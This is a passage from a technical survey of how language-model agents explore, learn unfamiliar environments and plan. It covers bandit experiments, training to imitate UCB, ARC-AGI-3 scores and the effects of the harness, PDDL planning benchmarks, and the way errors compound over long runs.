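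Even the effect of a default depends on the words around it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) measures how a pre-filled choice changes a model's probabilities when a group's outcome depends on everyone's decision. It concludes that testing the model alone is not enough, because how a choice is worded and presented can determine the output. A company that tests an agent with one set of prompts therefore cannot assume that the agent will choose the same way on a website that phrases the options differently.

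## Training and algorithms that improve exploration

Prompt wording can distort a model's choices, but a harness can also use the prompt to support them. Other remedies give part of the decision to an algorithm outside the model or retrain the model.

### Statistics in the prompt

In 2024, the only prompt that made GPT-4 explore reliably included a summary of tries and average rewards. In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) also had software calculate the two parts of each option's UCB score for the model: its average reward so far (the exploitation value) and the bonus for uncertainty.

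In one of these prompts, the model plays a fashion assistant for an online shop. The prompt names five items, explains that a good strategy has to balance exploration and exploitation, and gives a line of figures for each item. After one try of each, the figures are:

| Item | Average reward | Exploration bonus | Exploitation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stellar Sheen Shawl | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Faithful Fantasy Frock | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
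| Supreme Sylvan Sandals | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Bespoke Bliss Blouse | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Silk Spectrum Slip | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The prompt ends with the question of which item to choose next. UCB adds the last two columns and selects the item with the highest total, which is the frock at 2.00. Greedy choice also selects the frock in this round, but later the bonus can lead UCB to select an item with a lower average and fewer tries.

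Nie and colleagues tested this on 16 simple bandits and two contextual ones. In the contextual bandits, the agent recommends one of 10 or 30 films to a different user each round, based on a description of the user and five numbers that represent the user's taste. The contextual version of UCB scores a film by

$$x^\top\hat{\theta}_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top (D_a^\top D_a + \lambda I)^{-1} x}.$$

Here $x$ describes the current case, $\hat{\theta}_a$ comes from a regression on past ratings of film $a$, and $D_a$ lists the cases in which the agent recommended that film. The number $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\lambda$ stabilizes the regression, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The square root is large when the current case differs from those in $D_a$. Again, the prompt contained both parts of the score.

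The table shows win rates. An agent wins a comparison if it earns significantly more than another agent over 30 runs on the same bandit, and ties do not count as wins.

| Agent | Simple bandits (%) | Contextual bandits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full history | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, tries and averages | 34.8 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, UCB values | 32.2 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, best version trained on UCB | 65.6 | 89.3 |
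| Gemini 1.5 Pro, full history | 45.5 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, tries and averages | 60.0 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, UCB values | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| UCB itself | 90.6 | 96.4 |

In simple bandits, the UCB values helped no more than a plain list of tries and averages. They helped greatly in the contextual bandits, where a few averages cannot summarise the history, but there the software had already done nearly all the calculation. Gemini 1.5 Pro would have matched UCB exactly if it had added two numbers for each film and chosen the highest total. Its win rate was much lower than UCB's, so it must often have chosen a different film.

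Showing models examples of good exploration had mixed effects. Adding five recorded UCB runs to the prompt raised Flash's win rate in simple bandits from 34.8 to 50.2 per cent but lowered Pro's from 60.0 to 56.4 per cent. In contextual bandits, Pro's win rate fell from 64.3 to 25.0 per cent.

### Letting an algorithm make the choice

A harness can avoid such deviations by leaving the final choice to an algorithm. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, used the model only to predict rewards. Each option $i$ has a list of features $x_i$, and $D_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier choices and rewards. In every round, the software asks for a separate prediction for each option and takes the highest:

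$$\hat{r}_{t,i} = \text{LLM}(D_{t-1}, x_i), \qquad i_t = \arg\max_i \hat{r}_{t,i}.$$

The algorithm then adds the chosen option's features and reward to the record. The temperature starts high and falls over time, so at first the predictions vary and the algorithm tries different options.

Sun and colleagues describe this as a form of Thompson sampling, but it lacks that method's guarantees. Thompson sampling draws from beliefs that narrow as evidence accumulates. Nothing ensures that the spread of a language model's predictions matches its actual uncertainty, and Sun and colleagues had to set the schedule for lowering the temperature themselves. Fixed temperatures worked less well.

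Their other algorithm separates prediction from exploration completely. The model predicts a loss $\hat{l}_i$ (the reward with its sign reversed) for each option at temperature zero. If option $j$ has the lowest predicted loss, the software chooses each other option with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{\mu + \gamma(\hat{l}_i - \hat{l}_j)}$$

and gives the remaining probability to $j$. With five options, $\mu = 5$ and $\gamma = 10$, an option that looks 0.2 worse than the best has a 14 per cent chance, and one that looks 0.8 worse has 8 per cent. No option's probability reaches zero, so one unlucky result cannot eliminate the best option permanently.

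With GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16 options, both algorithms had lower regret than the same model choosing directly, whether the reward function was linear or one of three more complicated functions. The version with varying predictions did better than the other, but its results differed more from run to run.

The hybrid's advantage depended on whether the option labels meant anything to the model before it received feedback. In one test, the model matched passages of text to the names of people or things mentioned in them, and direct choice did about as well as reward prediction. In another, it matched product descriptions to category numbers, whose meaning it could learn only from feedback. The hybrid earned much more reward in this test with all four models tested, and its advantage grew when the number of options rose from 10 to 30.

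If the options are too numerous to list, the model can instead propose candidates for the algorithm, as in Harris and Slivkins's test.

### Posterior sampling in words

Posterior sampling requires probability distributions over possible worlds, which are often too complicated to compute. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, replaced the distributions with written descriptions and divided the algorithm among three language models:

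1. The designer writes down what the agent initially believes about the task and how uncertain each belief is.
2. At the start of an episode, the first model reads these beliefs and writes one specific hypothesis about how the task works.
3. The second model chooses every action in the episode as if this hypothesis were true.
4. After the episode, the third model rewrites the beliefs to take account of what happened, and the software returns to step 2.

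One test was Wordle, a game in which the player has six attempts to find a hidden five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The written beliefs list the letters confirmed or ruled out so far. The first model proposes a word that fits these beliefs, the second enters it, and the third adds the new information to the beliefs. The guesses vary because many words still fit, even though no prompt tells any of the models to explore.

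With GPT-4o, this agent had lower regret than three other agent designs in Wordle and in a similar game with a three-digit code. With Reflexion, one of those three designs, the model's early advice to itself was to try new letters or digits, with no explanation of how to choose them.

The method also worked on the bandit with one option that succeeds with probability 0.6 and four with probability 0.4, but only at a high enough temperature. At a temperature of 1 or below, the first model often wrote hypotheses that favoured the option with the most successes so far, which made the agent nearly greedy. At 1.2, the method had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling. This is weak evidence of better exploration, because a greedier agent often has an advantage over so few rounds.

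Random outcomes made longer tasks harder. In RiverSwim, an agent can collect 0.005 points at the downstream end of a river or swim against the current to collect 1 point. Each attempt to swim upstream succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. GPT-4o could not keep its written beliefs consistent even when the river had three positions, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, matched ordinary posterior sampling, but it also had trouble planning on a longer river. Switching to o1-mini barely helped the Reflexion agent, which stopped trying to swim upstream after failed attempts and collected the small reward instead.

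Posterior sampling also assumes that the truth is among the possibilities it starts with. In a customer service task, GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes and sometimes left out the real one. The agent did far better than the alternatives when the researchers made sure the list contained the correct solution, but a company with a new problem could not do this.

### Training on the choices of UCB

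Nie and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate UCB. They ran UCB on many bandit problems and trained the model to predict each of UCB's choices from the history, written as text. This method applies Algorithm Distillation to a general language model.

The trained Flash model had a higher win rate than the larger Pro model in both kinds of bandit. Some of the skill also transferred from easy bandits to hard ones. A version trained only on easy bandits with five options won 48.4 per cent of comparisons on hard bandits with 20 options, against 34.0 per cent for untrained Flash with a summary.

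In the contextual bandits, the trained model had a win rate of 89.3 per cent when software supplied the UCB values in every round. When the prompt contained only the history, the same model's win rate was 28.6 per cent, so it had mostly learned to use the supplied values rather than to choose well without them.

### The gap between knowing and doing

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, investigated why Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, explore poorly. The models stopped trying new options after about ten rounds. With ten options and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the options and the two larger ones 65 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25 per cent.

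The smallest model also copied the most common action in its context, regardless of the reward. When the researchers gave it histories of random choices and repeated the last action up to 100 more times, it picked the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time. The largest model did so only 14 per cent of the time, but it was strongly greedy.

To test whether the largest model lacked the necessary knowledge, they asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of each option and act on the result. They counted a calculation as correct if it identified the option that UCB would choose. The table gives the results as shares of all rounds.

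| Calculation | Took UCB's choice (%) | Took the best option already tried (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.6 | 58.1 | 10.6 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 7.2 | 2.0 |

By these figures, the model calculated correctly in about 90 per cent of rounds, although the paper's text gives 87 per cent. In 64 per cent of the correctly calculated rounds, it then chose the best option it had already tried. That choice can differ from UCB's only if UCB favours an option the model has never tried. The gap between knowing and doing was therefore mainly a failure to try something new, even just after the model had calculated that it should.

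Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning on their written reasoning and choices, which reduced regret for both. After 30,000 updates, the smaller model tried 12 percentage points more of the options, although it had tried fewer after the first 10,000. The share of choices that copied the most frequent action in the context fell from 70 to 35 per cent when the context contained at most ten repetitions, but stayed high when it contained many.

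The trained models still explored less well than UCB. With 20 options, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds, but UCB uses the first 20 of those rounds to try each option once. Making the agent try every option at the start greatly reduced regret, which suggests that the models could use the information once they had it. Giving the smallest model an extra point during training for each new option it tried raised the share of options it explored from 50 to 70 per cent.

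Imitation worked better than reinforcement learning here. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 32,000 runs of UCB had about the same regret as UCB itself.

### How a good average can hide permanent failures

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show why low regret may not mean that a model has learned to explore. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on runs of 50 rounds and tested them on runs of 300. One version learned to imitate written-out UCB calculations. The others used reinforcement learning, with rewards for high payouts, low regret or making the same choice as UCB.

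The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on bandits with five options. A suffix failure here is a run in which the agent never chose the best option in the second half.

| Agent | Average reward | Best option chosen (%) | Suffix failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 1.01 | 71.7 | 25.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6 | 4.7 |
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1 | 0.0 |
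| Imitation of UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81.3 | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for payouts | 1.01 | 79.8 | 4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for low regret | 1.01 | 81.1 | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7 | 9.4 |

The model trained to match UCB earned slightly more than UCB but had twice as many suffix failures, six compared with three. Each agent played only 64 runs, so this difference could be due to chance. The difference between the trained model and the untrained one, which had no suffix failures, is harder to attribute to chance. The untrained model avoided them by continuing to try poor options, which is also why it earned so little.

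Greedy choice shows most clearly that an agent can earn a high average reward despite failing to explore. It earned slightly more than Thompson sampling even though it permanently stopped choosing the best option in a quarter of its runs. This can happen because such failures are uncommon and because the option an agent settles on may be nearly as good as the best.

The length of the test also matters. Suppose a careful agent loses 15 points to exploration over 300 rounds. A hasty agent loses only 5 points in most runs, but in 5 per cent of runs it settles permanently on an option that gives 0.5 points less per round, which costs 150 points. Its average loss is

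$$0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 150 = 12.25,$$

so the hasty agent looks better. Over 3,000 rounds, a failed run costs 1,500 points and the hasty agent's average loss rises to about 80. If the careful agent's loss grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as UCB's does, it reaches only about 21.

The written reasoning of the model trained to match UCB revealed a likely cause of its failures. In 98 per cent of cases, it used a formula close to UCB but with one important change:

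$$\hat{\mu}_t(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_t(a)+1)}{N_t(a)}}.$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_t(a)$ is the average reward of option $a$ by round $t$, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $C$ sets the size of the bonus. UCB has $\log t$ in the numerator, so the bonus of a neglected option keeps growing. In the learned formula, the bonus depends only on how often the agent has tried the option, so it stops changing once the agent stops trying it. For example, if $C = 0.5$ and an option's only try gave 0.3 while a rival averages 1.0, the neglected option's score under the learned formula is 0.72 in every later round, and the agent never returns to it unless the rival's average falls. With only these two options, UCB would try it again after about 24 rounds.

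Chen and colleagues trace this to the reward, which the model earns for matching UCB. UCB explores early and later mostly takes the option with the best average. Even in the first 50 rounds, it made this greedy choice 83 per cent of the time. A model can therefore earn most of the reward without learning when to explore.

A model trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 to imitate UCB's written calculations made arithmetic errors when given negative rewards, and sometimes did not use the values it had just calculated. The model rewarded for matching UCB's choices handled unfamiliar rewards better.

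### Task training and unfamiliar environments

Reinforcement learning increased exploration in the bandit tasks of Schmied and colleagues, but it can also reduce exploration. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed agents in three text worlds involving household chores, school science and crafting. The agents had up to 100 steps to look around, with no task to complete. The researchers measured the share of important places, objects and possible actions that each agent discovered.

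Reinforcement learning on tasks raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B from 23.4 to 73.9 per cent. But the share of the environment it discovered when left to explore fell from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 22.2 to 12.6 per cent. Part of the decline came from stopping early. In the science world, Qwen3-4B averaged 43 steps after training, down from 88.

These results probably differ from the bandit results because the training rewarded different behaviour. In a new bandit, an agent has to try several options to earn a high reward, so reinforcement learning can favour exploration. An agent that practises tasks in familiar kinds of environments can often succeed without exploring. However, heavy post-training does not always lead to narrow exploration, since Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5 per cent of the listed items without any extra training by the researchers.

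Ye and colleagues reduced the problem by adding practice runs that rewarded discovery, one for every five task runs. The success rate of Qwen3-4B rose further, to 77.2 per cent, and to 79.5 per cent if the agent could explore before it received the task. In failed runs, this training also cut the share of repeated actions from 63.4 to 24.9 per cent. Rewarding discovery requires a list of what there is to discover, which is much easier to make for a simulated world than for a company's computer system.

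### When to use a numerical bandit

An ordinary bandit algorithm is usually the better choice if someone can list the options, every result is a number and the same decision recurs many times. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, UCB had a much higher win rate than any language model on simple bandits and also came first on contextual ones. They designed the contextual bandits to meet the algorithm's assumption that rewards are linear, so its advantage there may not carry over to all real recommendations.

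The numerical methods also need less computation. When Sun and colleagues tested linear rewards, contextual UCB had lower regret than letting the model choose directly. Their best hybrid only matched contextual UCB's regret, and with 16 options it needed 16 model calls per round, or 4,800 over 300 rounds, while UCB needs only a few simple calculations.

A language model is more useful when the text describing an option contains information about its likely reward, or when nobody can list the options in advance. A shop choosing among five home page banners can use UCB, but a support agent diagnosing why a customer's internet connection keeps failing first needs a list of possible causes, which UCB cannot supply.

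## Learning unfamiliar environments and planning in them

A bandit algorithm needs a list of options and a reward after each choice. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent may have neither, so it has to find out what its actions do and what counts as success before it can plan. The best evidence that general models can do this comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions. The leading models scored under 1 per cent on it in March 2026, and by November one had scored 100 per cent, although that result depended heavily on the harness.

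### Games without stated rules or goals

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 25 of them public. At each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move. Depending on the game, a move can be pressing one of five keys, undoing or clicking a cell. The prompt tells a model to win but not how, and nothing explains the controls. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) analyses public games including BP35, in which the player has to discover that gravity can pull upwards and that clicking a green support removes it.

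Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic kind of move, while later levels add new rules and combine them with old ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go", so that players have to rely on general ideas like objects, symmetry and gravity. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had completed. Some people can therefore solve each game, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

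The score compares the agent's number of moves with a human baseline. For level $l$, the baseline $h_l$ is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished the level on their first encounter with it. If the agent finishes in $a_l$ moves, its score for the level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero. The game's score is a weighted average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Suppose an agent finishes three of five levels, matching the baseline on the first and taking twice as many moves on the other two. Its score for the game is

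$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25}{1+2+3+4+5} = 15\%.$$

A cap prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others.

The benchmark counts only moves in the game. An agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves without penalty, so the benchmark measures how much experience an agent needs but not how much computation it uses.

### Results from March to November 2026

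The official results come from private games. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and provides no tools. A provider adapter is a harness that uses the memory features a company has built for its own model. The table shows scores in per cent.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | not reported |
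| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

The best score in March was less than a tenth of what an agent would earn by finishing only the first of five levels in every game at the human pace. The figures for GPT-6 Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

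Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reported 79 per cent, and Faisal reported 81.2 per cent in December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the model at 97.7 per cent. That score was probably achieved with a provider adapter, because the listed figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores.

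On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, a very large improvement for about two months. News coverage often compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness, as the news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

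The model's notes show some of what it learned. In one game, it referred to the mechanisms by number and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program that found routes, then added combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

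Smaller models can also learn the games. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on an open model that ran on one graphics card without internet access. The agent tested its guesses with short series of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable programs. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of a separate competition. Nobody trained its weights on the test games, so it had to learn their rules from its context and files. Reinforcement learning on earlier runs did improve the weights used in one of Frieder's selected submissions, and that training may have taught the model how to approach such games in general.

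### What the harness changes

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the way the official harness handled the model's history. Each turn went as follows:

1. The harness sent the model the current grid and a record of earlier moves, with the model's short visible notes.
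2. The model reasoned privately and then output a reply that ended with a move.
3. The harness carried out the move, added the reply and the new grid to the record, and discarded the private reasoning.
4. If the record was longer than 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

Without its earlier reasoning, the model had a record of the keys it had pressed but not of the theories it had been testing, unless it had stated them in its visible replies. It therefore had to work out much of the game again at every move. Deleting old messages also removed the evidence for what it had learned. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters can hold at most 42 grids, and a long game takes many more moves than that.

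OpenAI changed two settings, to keep the private reasoning in the history and to use compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The company published only the combined effect, so we don't know how much each setting contributed.

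Both settings are standard in OpenAI's own products, including Codex, and OpenAI trains its models to work with them, so the official harness tested the model in conditions unlike its training. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra on private games support OpenAI's explanation. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning turned off. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 per cent at the low setting to 62.7 per cent at the maximum.

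Astra did better on the standard harness with no private reasoning (35.2 per cent) than with a little. This may be because it then had to do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

A harness can also help a model learn a game's rules and plan with them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past observations, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4 per cent with this harness on the same public games where it had scored 13.3 and 38.3 per cent. Some of this gain comes from reruns, because the researchers used a higher reasoning setting to retry every game with a score below 80 and kept the better result.

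The ARC Prize Foundation objects to harnesses built for its games because the resulting scores may reflect the ingenuity of the harness designers. In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent on a version of one game without such a harness and 97.1 per cent with one. On BP35, it scored 0.0 per cent both with and without the harness. The researchers had designed the harness using only three public games, and its strategy did not work on every other game. The objection is weaker for retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no information about the games and which companies use for ordinary work. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

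A benchmark score therefore describes a model and a harness together. If a company tests an agent and then changes how the harness stores the history, the result may no longer apply, even though the model is the same. In safety tests, a model that lacks a dangerous ability in a minimal harness might have it in a better one, so testers need to use a harness at least as good as those that users can build.

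### Wrong beliefs and familiar patterns

A winning score does not show that the agent understood the game completely. Liu and colleagues compared 144 successful games by people who thought aloud with 119 successful games by models in three specialised harnesses. The models accepted 593 false conclusions about the rules as true. Their records show later corrections for 451 of these, and the models won despite the other 142. The models also recovered from 728 of the 822 attempts that missed an intended goal, while people recovered from 916 of 1,002.

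These recovery rates are probably too high for games in general, because the sample includes only wins, and an agent that never recovers from a serious mistake does not win. Liu and colleagues found only 15 accepted false conclusions among the people, but this does not show that people accept fewer than models do. Models write down their beliefs in notes and code, while a person may never say a false belief aloud.

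The models tended to explore with a specific idea in mind. When gathering information, they explored something unfamiliar without a hypothesis in 11 per cent of their actions, compared with 41 per cent for people. Both groups tested hypotheses in about half of these actions. The models also recognised a rule sooner, on average 24 moves after first triggering it, compared with 91 for people. The people were told to explain their thinking in detail and not to hurry, which may account for some of this difference.

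Prior knowledge helped both groups. In 22 per cent of the models' successful games, the records contained comparisons with something familiar, such as peg solitaire. Companies may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The foundation argues in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper that this happened with its earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, so a model still has to learn their rules as it plays. But practice on related games could make that learning much easier than in a truly unfamiliar environment.

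The benchmark's main limit is that its games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals. An action taken in a given state always has the same effect, so the agent can reject a rule after one contrary result and never has to average noisy ones. This may be why models can do so well here and still explore poorly in bandits, where a good option can fail by chance. The games also pause while the agent thinks. Liu and colleagues recommend tests with hidden states, delayed effects and random outcomes, all of which are common in real work.

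### Planning with a complete description

Learning a game and planning in it both affect an ARC-AGI-3 score. To measure planning separately, researchers give a model a full description of the environment. They usually write it in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which lists the facts that can be true and the actions that change them. Here is an action for driving a truck:

```
(:action drive
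  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
```

The action is possible only if truck `?t` is in the first city and a road connects the two cities. Afterwards the truck is in the second city and no longer in the first. Similar definitions cover loading and unloading a package. A second file gives the starting situation and the goal. For example, the truck and the package start in Paris, a road connects Paris with London, and the goal is to get the package to London.

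A valid plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. A plan that drives first is invalid, because the truck cannot load a package in Paris once it is in London. In general, we can write a state $s$ as the set of facts that are true. Each action $a_i$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(a_i)$, facts it adds and facts it deletes. A plan of $n$ actions is valid if, for every step $i$,

$$\text{pre}(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1}, \qquad s_i = \big(s_{i-1} \setminus \text{del}(a_i)\big) \cup \text{add}(a_i),$$

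and the final state $s_n$ contains every fact in the goal. A simple program can check this.

Finding a plan is much harder than checking one, because the number of possible states grows very quickly. With ten cities, one truck and ten packages, each package can be in any city or in the truck, which gives $10 \times 11^{10}$ states, or about 259 billion. Classical planners are programs that search these states using rules that estimate which ones are closest to the goal.

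### From PlanBench failures to competitive planning

PlanBench, a planning benchmark from 2023, became the usual evidence that language models could not plan. Its best-known tasks come from Blocksworld, where an agent moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. These tasks have at most five blocks and can each be solved in 16 steps or fewer, but early models could not solve them reliably. Some models solved none when researchers replaced words like "stack" with meaningless ones, which suggested that these models had been relying on familiar text.

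In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models had one attempt at each task and no tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes per task. A program checked every plan the models produced. In a second version of the tasks, random strings replaced all the names, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

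| Solver | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with obscured names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, but its lead depends on the choice of domains. In Childsnack, where the agent makes sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini solved 44 tasks and Scorpion Maidu 23. Without this domain, the planner would lead by 211 to 201. It was also clearly better at coordinating planetary rovers and at Sokoban, a box-pushing game. The planners typically finish within seconds on one processor core, while the language models need large amounts of specialised hardware.

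The results with obscured names show that Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning no longer depends much on familiar words. Recognising the domains does not explain its success with these names. Its written reasoning often identified four of the domains from their structure alone, so it might have remembered a strategy for them. But it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains after the names were obscured, and seven fewer in the four it never identified.

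La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested newer models on PlanBench. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 to 99 per cent of each of four problem sets, two of which used obscured names. GPT-5.4 solved only 7 to 49 per cent when it planned alone. It solved 90 to 100 per cent when it translated the problem into PDDL, other model calls corrected the translation, and a classical planner did the planning.

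GPT-5.4's low scores may reflect the test more than the model, since the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77 per cent alone. La Malfa and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each plan matched a reference solution. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, the success rate in each set varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. Corrêa and colleagues checked plans with a program, which does not have this problem.

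It accepted any valid plan, however long. Classical planners remain clearly better when the task is to find the shortest one.

### When a valid plan fails

Checking a plan against a PDDL description shows that the plan works if every action has exactly the effect described, but real actions can fail. If each step of a 20-step plan succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the plan succeeds only $0.95^{20} \approx 36$ per cent of the time. GPT-5 and the Gemini models can now produce valid plans of more than 200 steps. Even if each step were 99 per cent reliable, a 200-step plan would succeed about 13 per cent of the time.

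An agent can do much better if it observes the result of each step and tries again after a failure. If a failed step changes nothing, the 20-step plan eventually succeeds, after about 21 step attempts on average. Retrying in this way requires a policy for every state the agent might reach, not one fixed sequence of actions. It does not help if a failure is permanent. The agent must also notice the failure, and its own errors can accumulate in the context during a long task.

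Random outcomes can also change which plan is best. Suppose the direct road to London gets the truck there 70 per cent of the time and otherwise wrecks it, while a longer detour has two stages that each succeed 90 per cent of the time. The detour works 81 per cent of the time. The kind of PDDL in these tests has no probabilities, so both routes are equally valid plans. To compare their chances of success, the agent needs a model with probabilities, such as a Markov decision process.

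A plan can also solve the problem as described but fail because the description is wrong. If the description of the truck omits fuel, a planner may send the truck further than it can drive, and the checking program will accept the plan. A language model that writes the description can introduce such errors. In hard Sokoban problems tested by La Malfa and colleagues, translating the task into PDDL for a planner lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 78 to 20 per cent but raised GPT-5-mini's from about 13 to 34 per cent.

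Sometimes the instructions are ambiguous. In a travel-planning benchmark that La Malfa and colleagues examined, the reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the departure city, so plans that were sensible under that interpretation were scored as failures.

An agent that can act in the environment can find such mistakes by comparing what the description predicts with what happens. The harness by Zeng and colleagues does this by testing a model's program of the rules against the history of the game. The comparison can expose a rule that conflicts with what the agent has observed, but not a false rule about a situation it hasn't yet met.

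## Repeated errors, goal drift and stored memories

An agent can catch some of its mistakes by comparing its predictions with its record of past results. But that record also contains the agent's own wrong answers, departures from its goal and faulty notes, and these can mislead it later. This can happen within a few steps or build up over a long task. The problem can also carry over to new tasks if software saves parts of the record and inserts them into later prompts.

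### Error rates and run length

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It completes $n$ steps without an error with probability $p^n$, so the run length it completes half the time is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

This is about 69 steps if $p$ is 0.99 and 693 steps if $p$ is 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that single-step tests can hide progress. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks small on such a test, but it makes the run ten times as long.

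The formula is too pessimistic for an agent that corrects its mistakes and too optimistic for one whose error rate rises during the run. To test whether the error rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

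The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, accuracy would have to be about 95.5 per cent or less on every turn, including the first, to produce this result. The measured accuracy on single turns fell as the runs went on.

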